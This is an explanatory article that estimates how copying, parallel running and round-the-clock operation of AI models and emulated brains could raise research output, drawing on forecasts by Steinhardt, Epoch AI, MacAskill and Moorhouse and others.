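# How copying, parallel running and lack of sleep in digital minds affect collective intelligence and innovation

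## How digital minds differ from human brains, and what has to be estimated

A digital mind is a mind-like system that runs as software on a computer. Writers on the subject discuss two kinds. AI models include the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Emulated brains, or uploads, would be computer simulations of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. AI models already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make an upload. Because an operator can copy software, run many copies at once and leave them running through the night, both kinds raise the question of how much faster a field of research would move.

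The term "digital mind" implies nothing about consciousness, although some authors use it with consciousness in mind. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), for example, discusses what humans might owe to such minds. Research output can be estimated without settling whether digital minds are conscious. Holden Karnofsky believes accurate simulations of people would be conscious, but he writes in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* that they could be enormously productive even if they were not.

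An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set the weights by training, a long and expensive computation that gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Running the trained model is called inference, and each running instance is a copy. All copies of a model share the same weights and differ only in what each one has read and done since it started.

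Digital researchers differ from human ones in three ways that matter for the estimate. The figures on human upbringing below come from Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), an early survey of the subject. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that an operator could probably run about twenty times more digital researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

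| | Human researcher | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Nine months of gestation, then two to three decades before productive work | Hours to weeks for a twentyfold increase, if the hardware is available |
| Training time | Years, for every person separately | One training run, which serves every copy |
| Operating hours per year | About 2,000 (one work-year) | Up to 8,760 (every hour of the calendar year) |

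For a human, the first two rows largely describe the same years, because people learn as they grow up, and each new person starts again from nothing. For a digital mind, the two rows describe separate processes. Training is expensive but happens once, and each further copy costs only the hardware it occupies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that when an operator deletes an old digital mind, a fully fledged copy of the newest version can replace it at once, whereas humans need nine months to produce "a drooling baby".

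### Where the argument came from

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what copying would do to a labour market if engineers learned to simulate brains before they learned to design intelligence from scratch. A copy of a simulated brain, or upload, needs no childhood or schooling and starts work with everything the original knew. His example is a contract lawyer who is offered a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires that its wages cover some minimum. If wages are well above that minimum, she agrees even when the copy must borrow the price of its own hardware. Even a few people who reason this way will keep making copies until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work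 and a large share of the total are copies of one woman. Total wealth rises, while income per head falls.

Hanson's essay mentions innovation only in passing, noting that knowledge seems to grow faster when the population is larger. But he had already recognized that training could be shared among copies, and he compared its economics to those of software, where selling many copies has to recover a large initial cost. He also saw reasons why copies might be worth less than their number suggests. Copies of the same upload think alike, which is a disadvantage in jobs that reward creativity. People learn most of what a job requires by watching and working with colleagues, so a fast upload among slow humans gains less than its speed would imply. And after hundreds or thousands of years of subjective experience, an upload might become less and less able to learn. The concern about similarity has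 held up best, because copies of an AI model differ even less than Hanson's uploads, which would live separate lives after being copied.

In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about machine intelligence in general. He wrote that each new copy could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had gathered.

Sotala then sorted the advantages into four groups. Hardware advantages are greater parallel power and higher serial speed, meaning how fast one mind gets through steps that must follow one another. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month each year. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's access to its own code, which would let it improve its algorithms, build new specialised modules or change its motivation. Co-operative advantages include self-copying, joint work without conflicts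 of interest, clearer communication and the direct transfer of skills. The last group consists of human handicaps, chiefly biases in reasoning that a digital mind might lack.

Sotala classes work without rest as a form of self-improvement because he treats fatigue as a feature of motivation. He borrows Carl Shulman's idea of saving a snapshot of an upload while it is rested and keen, then deleting the upload when it tires and running the snapshot again. The new copy would lack whatever the tired one had learned since the snapshot, so this method suits short tasks better than long projects. A designed AI might be built without boredom. Sotala is cautious about how many of the advantages he lists will arise. Copying depends on having enough hardware, and nearly all the others depend on minds being easy to modify, which he leaves as an open question.

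Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by what they can do. His definitions are given in the EA Forum wiki entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

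Copying and parallel running lead towards collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet to show how this differs from speed superintelligence. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. A collective gains when the work can be split into parts, but communication between them adds overhead. *Superintelligence 5* also asks how much technological progress would speed up if a huge number of merely human-level agents joined the economy, but it doesn't offer an answer.

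### Six advantages, and what counts against them

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. The right-hand column below shows which quantity each would change in an estimate of research output.

| Advantage | What it consists of | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Time per task, and how much copies can tell one another |
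| Internal processing speed | More computing power allows faster steps of reasoning, or more lines of reasoning at once | Human-equivalent work per hour of running |
| Working memory and memorisation | A far larger working memory, and recall of large parts of the internet | The ability of each copy |
| Substrate independence | The same system can move to another computer, including a better one | The number of copies and their running time |
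| Lossless replication | Code and memory state both copy exactly, and an operator can pause or restore any instance | The number of copies |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Records of one instance's experience can train others, and identical instances can pool the raw learning signal | How quickly all copies learn what one has learned |

The list does not include freedom from sleep, and the closest entry is the ability to start and stop instances at will. All six advantages grow with computing power. Faster computers also help human researchers, but Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit disproportionately, widening the gap over time. Current models already have some of these advantages, such as fast reading, while others are only possibilities, such as moving a system to different hardware while it runs.

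The same paper also lists several disadvantages of digital computation. Analog computation, of which the brain is the usual example, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems also have to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever they interact with the physical world.

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, observed in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that machines exchange gigabits per second and humans only bits, although the human brain computes a great deal. He called the ratio of computing to communicating an "embodiment factor". The comparison seems to favour machines, which can share their results about as fast as they compute them. But Genewein and colleagues report that Lawrence's later work raises an objection. Because people can communicate so little, they have to compress what they know into deep models and abstractions, and a machine without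 that pressure may never learn to do so. Genewein and colleagues reply, without claiming to settle the question, that training on human text seems to give models a working grasp of human abstractions.

A related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier, is that systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. In their thought experiment, a modern model learns from as much text as today's models do, but all of it from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, though this is a judgement of plausibility rather than an experimental result. If they are right, the barrier would limit innovation more than ordinary problem-solving. A large collective could still search, combine and check existing ideas at great scale, but greater numbers would help much less with the rarer step of finding a new concept.

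### What carries over from emulated brains

Much of the early reasoning concerned uploads, and only the parts that follow from being software apply to AI models. Operators can copy, back up and pause both uploads and AI models, and run them at different speeds, but hardware limits their number. Both can also do research that requires only a computer. Karnofsky imagines an upload in a simple virtual office, answering email and writing memos like a remote worker.

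Skills do not carry over so easily from uploads to AI models. An upload of a good chemist would keep her tacit knowledge, her judgement about which experiments to drop, and her ability to learn new techniques. It might also get tired and bored as she does, unless somebody edited those effects out. An AI model doesn't need sleep, but it doesn't inherit a person's full set of skills, and its abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs, but also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of present models. Difficulty with very long tasks may be the closest AI equivalent of fatigue.

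The hardware differs too, because an upload has to reproduce everything relevant that a brain does, while the designers of an AI can use any method that works. Hanson's wage argument assumes that uploads own their earnings and decide whether to copy themselves, so it has to be adapted for AI models. The company that holds a model's weights makes that decision, and it will run another copy as long as the work is worth more than the hardware costs.

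### From copies to innovation

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge better than its members could alone. Innovation is the production of new ideas, methods and designs that work and that others can build on. A group can be collectively intelligent without being innovative. For example, a thousand copies that vote on exam questions may beat any single copy without discovering anything new. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collective intelligence in human organisations depends mainly on parallel work and on the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copying provides plenty of parallel work, but they consider it an open research question whether copies of one model can be diverse enough if they are given different instructions and reading material.

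An estimate of the effect on innovation therefore takes several steps:

1. Count the copies that the available hardware can run at once.
2. Convert their running hours and speed into human work-years of 2,000 hours.
3. Add what the copies gain by sharing one training run and learning from one another's work.
4. Subtract for mistakes that many copies repeat, and for the effort of coordinating them.
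5. Turn the remaining research effort into a rate of innovation, using an equation from growth economics.
6. Lower the result wherever experiments, computing power or human decisions hold the work up.
7. Allow for feedback, if the copies improve the software on which they themselves run.

One example covers all of these. A laboratory runs 100,000 copies of a model in a field that has 10,000 human researchers. Each copy is as able as a human researcher and thinks at human speed. The field's headcount therefore grows elevenfold, from 10,000 to 110,000. This figure is a starting point, to be raised because the copies work longer hours and lowered because 100,000 near-identical minds are not equivalent to 100,000 different people.

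Most steps in the estimate are multiplications, so errors in the inputs compound. Suppose five of the inputs could each be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five errors push the answer in the same direction, it will be 32 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer would typically be off by about a factor of five. Even a careful estimate of this kind gives an order of magnitude at best.

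The largest assumption in the example is that each copy matches a human researcher. This is a stronger assumption than "human-level AI" usually implies. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and the median human is not a researcher. Uneven abilities make the assumption even harder to meet. Suppose the copies do nine tenths of the field's work as well as any human but cannot do the last tenth at all. If every project needs both kinds of work in that proportion, the 10,000 humans can spend all their time on the last tenth, which supports ten times the field's former output. Once output reaches that level, another million copies would add nothing. If humans must do a third of the work, the limit is three times the former output.

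Counting one copy as one researcher can also underestimate the copy. The same authors expect the first system at the median human level to already be superhuman on many tasks, and a copy that reasons better than any human in the field would be worth more than one researcher. It therefore helps to check whether an estimate equates one copy with one researcher and, if so, on which tasks its author tested that.

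## How many copies can run at once

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how much computing power is available and how much each copy uses. One method divides the computation used in training by the computation one copy needs to produce a token. This gives the total number of tokens the same amount of computation could produce, not the number of copies that could run at once. Another method estimates the number of simultaneous copies by dividing the tokens an operator's inference chips can produce each second by the tokens each copy needs to produce each second. The two results are easy to confuse, and doing so can change an estimate severalfold.

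### Counting from the training run

In June 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast what large language models would be like in 2030. He reasoned that training a model means running many copies of it in parallel, so whoever trains a model already has the hardware to run a great many. His worked example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020:

1. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.
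2. A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The training compute would pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes.
3. People think at about 380 words a minute. At 1.33 tokens a word, that is about 500 tokens a minute.
4. At 500 tokens a minute, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens take 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 calendar years.

The third step is the weakest. Its figure of 380 words a minute is based on the short fragments of words in which people think. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words a minute, and GPT-3's training compute would then be enough for only about 310 years of thinking.

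For each token of training text, a model does one forward pass and then a backward pass, which adjusts the weights and takes about twice as much computation. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, so training on one token takes about as much computation as producing three. The computation used to train a model could therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, regardless of the model's size.

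This is why Steinhardt expected the budget to grow. He took 10²⁸ operations as the training compute of a 2030 model, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Developers who spend compute efficiently increase the model's size and its training data together, each by the square root of the increase in compute, which here is about 180. GPT-3 had too little data for its size, and correcting for that adds a factor of four. Steinhardt then lowered 180 to about 100, mainly because developers might run short of text. His central forecast is 1.8 million years of thinking, with a middle-half range of 400,000 to 10 million. (Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives 1.4 million, but the discrepancy is small beside that range.)

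### A budget of work is not a number of copies

The 1.8 million years of thinking could come from 1.8 million copies running for a year, or from 100,000 copies running for eighteen. How many copies can run at once depends on how fast the hardware works, which Steinhardt estimates from the length of the training run. He assumes that training takes no more than about 1.2 years. Hardware that can do 1.8 million years of thinking in 1.2 years can run 1.5 million copies at human speed. Running 100,000 copies would take one fifteenth of that hardware.

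Steinhardt also expects models to think about five times as fast as people, and he concludes that the copies could finish all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. His own hardware figure does not support this. Finishing in 2.4 months, a fifth of a year, would take 9 million copies at human speed or 1.8 million at five times human speed, and either would need six times the hardware he started with.

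Most of the gap comes from assuming that copies can run faster without using more computing power. A copy that thinks five times as fast produces five times as many tokens, so the same chips can run only a fifth as many copies, in this case 300,000. On the training hardware alone, the work takes 1.2 years however fast each copy runs. Steinhardt says an organisation with strong enough reasons might run ten times as many copies by acquiring more computing power, so 2.4 months isn't impossible, but somebody would have to pay for the additional chips.

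### Counting from the chips

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applies the hardware method to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in autumn 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI then had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for running models. At full speed, those chips could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. In practice, inference reaches perhaps 5 to 30% of full speed, so Epoch AI uses about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

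Usage provides a check on this. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens if they averaged 4,000 each. Adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two approaches and estimates a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

At the human pace of 500 tokens a minute, 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 26 million copies thinking without a break. That is seventeen times as many as Steinhardt's training hardware would run in 2030, and five years earlier. The difference is mostly due to model size. His figures imply a model that needs about 2 × 10¹³ operations per token, between 35 and 200 times as many as GPT-5, so counts of copies are comparable only if the models are of similar size.

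A model's token may also do less work than a token of human thought. To compare the two, Epoch AI uses tasks from METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks that people have also been timed on. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, whereas a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in that time. If one token of output equals one token of thought, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 80 million people working eight-hour days. Adjusting for GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks lowers that to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

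The same hardware would run far fewer emulated brains, only about 100,000 if simulating one takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a common but very uncertain guess. Epoch AI describes this count as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is actually 70 times smaller.

### How copies share a machine

Copies of a model can share weights, so running 100,000 copies does not require 100,000 sets of weights in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. To write the next token, the rack has to read about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, plus each copy's record of the text so far, which is about a quarter of a gigabyte for a copy that has read 8,000 tokens.

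One reading of the weights serves every copy in the batch, so adding a copy takes little extra time at first. At about 870 copies, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck, and beyond that point each new copy slows the others down. If every copy is working from 25,000 tokens of text, the rack reaches this point at only 130 copies.

Epoch AI corrected these calculations using 111 measured runs, then scaled them up to all 48,000 such racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those racks make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The middle column below shows the result divided by 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users find acceptable. The right-hand column compares the result with the needs of the laboratory with 100,000 copies, which together need about 830,000 tokens a second to think at human speed.

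| Text each copy works from | Output of all 48,000 racks, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Racks for 100,000 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 2 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 80 |

Research falls towards the bottom of the table, because a researcher has to keep track of a long project. If the copies also need as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, the number of racks needed rises from 80 to between roughly 270 and 2,700. The top of that range is about 190,000 chips, or a little under 6% of the racks in the table. A large company could afford that many. Nobody knows how big a model would have to be to match a human researcher, and a model that needs ten times the computation of Kimi K2.6 would need about ten times as many racks.

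Forecasts for the next few years go much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed, if humans think at 10 words a second, as the forecast assumes. Using Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute, or a little over 6 a second, the equivalent would be 79 million.

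### How fast the number grows

The number of copies can grow even when the model stays the same, because chips accumulate and software gets more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put this growth at about 25-fold a year, from a 10-fold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain in hardware.

The factor of 10 is based on falling prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a small open-weight model that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million, a 500-fold fall in less than three years. The factor of 2.5 is a rounded estimate of yearly growth in inference hardware. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that inference keeps a constant share of it. If both gains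 went entirely into running more copies of the same model, an operator with 100,000 copies would have 2.5 million a year later.

Multiplying these two numbers overstates how many copies can run at once. Prices fall partly because newer chips do more computation per dollar, but the growth in total computing power already includes those chips, so the product counts the improvement twice. Prices also fall when competition squeezes profit margins, which makes tokens cheaper for customers without letting the hardware run more copies.

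Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, offer a way to avoid this problem. They found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This threefold figure is the one to multiply by hardware growth.

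MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical argument for their tenfold figure, but whether it supports that figure depends on the evidence used. Effective training compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They suggest that doubling it roughly halves the cost of inference. One experiment they cite in a footnote supports roughly that trade-off, but it used a simple board game. For language models, the scaling results in the same footnote imply that halving the cost of inference takes four times the effective training compute, so a tenfold increase makes inference only about 3.2 times cheaper.

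| Estimate | Efficiency, per year | Hardware, per year | Copies of the same model, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, from prices | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with the language-model ratio | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 | 3.75 | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' efficiency with Epoch AI's hardware growth | 3 | 3.4 | 10 |

Genewein and colleagues get their hardware figure by multiplying 1.5 for better chips by 2.5 for rising investment, and they round the final product down to 10. The last two rows are not independent, because both draw partly on Gundlach and colleagues for the efficiency of inference. Even so, growth of about tenfold a year looks much better supported than 25-fold. In three years, 100,000 copies would grow to about 1.6 billion at 25-fold a year, compared with 100 million at tenfold.

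These rates may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the average over the next decade to fall to around twelvefold a year, unless AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because training runs will hit limits such as electricity supply. But Genewein and colleagues point out that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed workload by about three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

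### What prices show when the models keep changing

More recent estimates of the fall in price vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues' overall figure includes a 31-fold annual fall for the highest scores on a science test and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower decline, using an index of 21,024 posted prices adjusted for each model's ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, or roughly 1.7-fold. Nearly all the change came in months when new models went on sale, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

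These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averages over everything on the market, including models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose. A laboratory that runs its own model efficiently is closer to the cheapest option. It also pays for chips and electricity rather than list prices, so Zhu's index is a poor guide to how many copies it can run. Zhu's result is still evidence that prices across the whole market fall more slowly than the steepest declines.

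The price of a finished task would be more useful than the price of a token, because newer models often write more tokens to get an answer. However, the evidence on task prices is weaker. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any fall in his own data, but those data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. He also applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, so his result doesn't show that their estimate is wrong.

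All of these figures are for a fixed level of ability, but laboratories move to the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the same tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models got larger and reasoned at greater length. If a laboratory's spending on inference grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the investment trend that Genewein and colleagues use, and it always runs the newest model, it can afford fewer runs of those tests each year. So the number of copies it can run may grow tenfold a year at a fixed level of ability but shrink for the newest models.

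The number of copies that can run at once also depends on the kind of work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents, which read files, make changes and run tests over many steps, used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single round of reasoning about code. Most of the cost came from input, because an agent keeps rereading its own history. Costs also varied widely when the same agent attempted the same problem four times, so it is hard to predict how many agents a given set of chips will support.

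Rising cost per task need not mean that digital labour is getting more expensive, though. Redwood Research compared the cost of AI runs that solved METR's tasks with what a human would have cost on the same tasks. For each model, it used tasks at the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The ratio of AI cost to human cost had not increased across successive frontier models. Newer models use more computation, but on longer jobs for which a person would also charge more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* similarly argues that the newest abilities can be costly to use at first but are unlikely to stay so, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

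This suggests two calculations for the 100,000 copies. If a model that matches human researchers already exists, the number of copies can grow about tenfold a year from its starting level. If the model that matches them is the newest and largest available, the starting number may be small and grow only as that model gets cheaper to run.

### Fleets that already exist

Companies already run models on a scale that seems comparable to the example. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If 25 of every 26 tokens were input, as Epoch AI assumes for coding work, the models produced about 900,000 output tokens a second. That equals about 25,000 copies writing at any moment if each produces 35 tokens a second, or a little over 100,000 if each runs at the human pace of thought.

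By the simplest count, Meta already has the fleet in the example, but it hasn't gained 100,000 researchers. Much of the output goes into steps that a person would skip or do in their head, and employees discard some of it. Each copy also works on whatever an employee gives it, then waits for somebody to read the result.

The same problem affects any reported number of agents. An operator might count only the sessions producing tokens, or every open session, including those waiting for a test to finish or a human to reply. Several agents may also share a task that one person would do alone. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would buy about 5 million output tokens from a leading model. That is enough to keep seven copies thinking at human speed around the clock, but it makes more sense to count this as one engineer with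 an expensive tool than as a team of eight.

The potential numbers are much larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming. Is there work for them?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) argues that the computing power now under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. But research has to compete with paying customers for that capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has been growing about tenfold. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

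Finished work is a better measure of a fleet's research effort than the number of copies running. Measuring it requires knowing how many tasks the copies completed to an acceptable standard, how long those tasks would have taken a competent person, and how much time people spent setting them up and checking them. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers partly meets this standard because it uses tasks with known human times, but it applies only to work that GPT-5 could already do. Epoch AI also puts the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Even 1% of the 7 million would add about seven times that many workers if those copies could do the whole job.

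## What working without sleep and at higher speed adds

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time human works about 2,000 of them. A copy that thinks at human speed and never stops does about 4.4 work-years in each calendar year. The laboratory's 100,000 copies would do about 438,000 work-years a year, which is 44 times what the field's 10,000 human researchers do.

Most of this factor comes from working through evenings, weekends and holidays rather than from going without sleep. People are awake for about 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year, so a person who worked every waking hour would do 2.9 work-years each year. Giving up sleep as well would multiply that by 1.5.

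The factor of 4.4 for working around the clock belongs in an estimate only once. Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's hardware to 80 million people working eight-hour days already includes the hours the copies work at night, so multiplying that figure by 4.4 would count those hours twice.

In 2024 Rose Hadshar made this kind of conversion for Steinhardt's forecast, in which copies of a 2030 model do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Those are years of uninterrupted thinking, so they equal about 7.9 million work-years of eight hours a day, five days a week and fifty weeks a year. One person completes a fifth of a work-year in 2.4 months, so matching the copies would take about 40 million people. That is close to Germany's entire labour force and more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

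Hadshar converts the hours correctly, but she reuses Steinhardt's figure of 2.4 months, which Steinhardt's hardware could not achieve. That hardware could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, which would match about 6.6 million full-time workers.

### What people's other hours contribute

The factor of 4.4 is based on the assumptions that all human working hours are equal and all other hours are wasted, and neither is quite right. In a 2003 experiment, Van Dongen and colleagues assigned 48 healthy adults to eight, six or four hours in bed for fourteen nights, or to three nights without any sleep. People limited to six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory. By the end, some of their deficits were as large as those after two nights without sleep, yet they were largely unaware of the decline.

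A copy doesn't tire in this way, but whether that raises the factor depends on how its ability was measured. A comparison with an average hour of human work already includes human tiredness. If the copy was compared with a rested expert, the hours when people are tired should count for less. A person who has five good hours in each eight-hour day has only 1,250 a year, which raises the factor from 4.4 to 7.

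Sleep may also help people solve problems. Wagner and colleagues (2004) gave volunteers a number puzzle with a hidden rule that allowed a shortcut. They practised, then came back to the puzzle eight hours later. Of the 22 who had slept in between, 13 found the shortcut, compared with only 5 of 22 in each of two groups that had stayed awake, one overnight and the other during the day. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because the daytime group had not missed any sleep. The groups were small, though, and experiments with other kinds of puzzle have not always found that sleep helps.

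Any benefit of sleep already shows up in a researcher's work the next day, so an hour of human work depends partly on hours spent outside the office. A copy that works all night needs another way to sort through what it has learned.

### Time that copies lose

Copies also get interrupted. METR tests a new model with about 1,000 separate runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole process, including model setup and human checks for cheating, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

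The effect of a delay depends on its cause. If a machine fails, the fleet does less work, but if a copy has to wait for a person, the operator can give its share of the hardware to another copy. The delayed project finishes later, but total output need not fall as long as there is other useful work to do.

OpenAI's researchers don't seem to keep their agents running around the clock. The company counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent workday. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), average use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. If they had kept four agents running day and night, each of these researchers would have used 12 agent workdays per day, and the average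 across all researchers would have been at least eight.

Long projects are also limited by a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. At the human pace of 500 tokens a minute, a copy fills a window of 128,000 tokens with its own thoughts in a little over four hours, and a window of one million tokens in about 33 hours. Anything it reads fills the window sooner. Once the window is full, the copy has to work from a summary or discard some of the material.

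Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tested a remedy that resembles memory consolidation during sleep. Their model periodically stops to go over the recent text several times, stores what it needs in weights that can change while it runs, and then clears its record of the text. They tested it on artificial puzzles and on a mathematical reasoning task that a standard language model failed. More passes over the text improved the results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning. If the method also works for large research agents, they will have to spend some of their 8,760 hours a year on something like sleep.

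### Using idle hours and starting rested

An idle copy can prepare for questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into background information and a question. A model usually receives both together and does all its reasoning while the user waits. In this experiment, the model saw the background first and rewrote it to include inferences that might be useful. Once the question arrived, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell 2.5-fold.

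That saving assumes that a token produced while a user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in idle time. A laboratory whose chips are always busy has no idle time, so it would save less. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. In research, the next question often depends on a result that nobody has yet. Preparation makes more sense for material that thousands of copies will consult, such as a large body of code, because one copy can do the reading for all of them.

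Emulated brains could avoid fatigue by restarting from the rested snapshots described earlier. For longer jobs, Shulman (2010) suggests in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that the upload could first learn the material it needs. The operator would then save it again and start fresh copies from that state, each of which would do a short part of the job. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Some of that gain overlaps with the factor of 4.4, because he includes time lost to sleep among the reasons people's average productivity falls below their peak.

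Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which most uploads are temporary copies that exist for one short task. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, the blogger jefftk suggests using saved states of a mind to explore an uncertain assumption. The operator would assure some copies that the assumption is true and others that it is false, so each could follow one line of thought without keeping both possibilities in mind.

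An AI model starts every session in the same condition, so fatigue does not lower its average performance, and Shulman's severalfold gain does not apply. But operators can still avoid repeating work by having one copy read a project's documents, saving its state, and starting many others from there.

### Trading copies for speed

METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An operator can make a copy even faster by splitting each step of its computation across more chips, so that each chip finishes its share sooner. But the chips then spend more of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so the hardware produces less in total.

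Steinhardt's rule for trading throughput for speed is that cutting total throughput by a factor of k makes each copy k² times as fast. An operator can therefore replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If k is 5, one copy running at 25 times the original speed replaces 125 copies and does a fifth of their combined work.

The table applies the rule to the laboratory. The last column shows how long one copy needs to do thinking that would take a human 2,000 hours, when every step depends on the one before.

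| k | Copies | Speed, relative to a human | Work-years per calendar year | Time for a 2,000-hour chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 438,000 | 83 days |
| 2 | 12,500 | 4 | 219,000 | 21 days |
| 5 | 800 | 25 | 87,600 | 3.3 days |

These figures assume the original copies already run as fast as the chips allow without losing throughput. Below that speed, running fewer copies faster leaves the total work unchanged. Steinhardt thought speed-ups of at least 100-fold were probably possible, although he noted newer chips were leaving less room for this technique.

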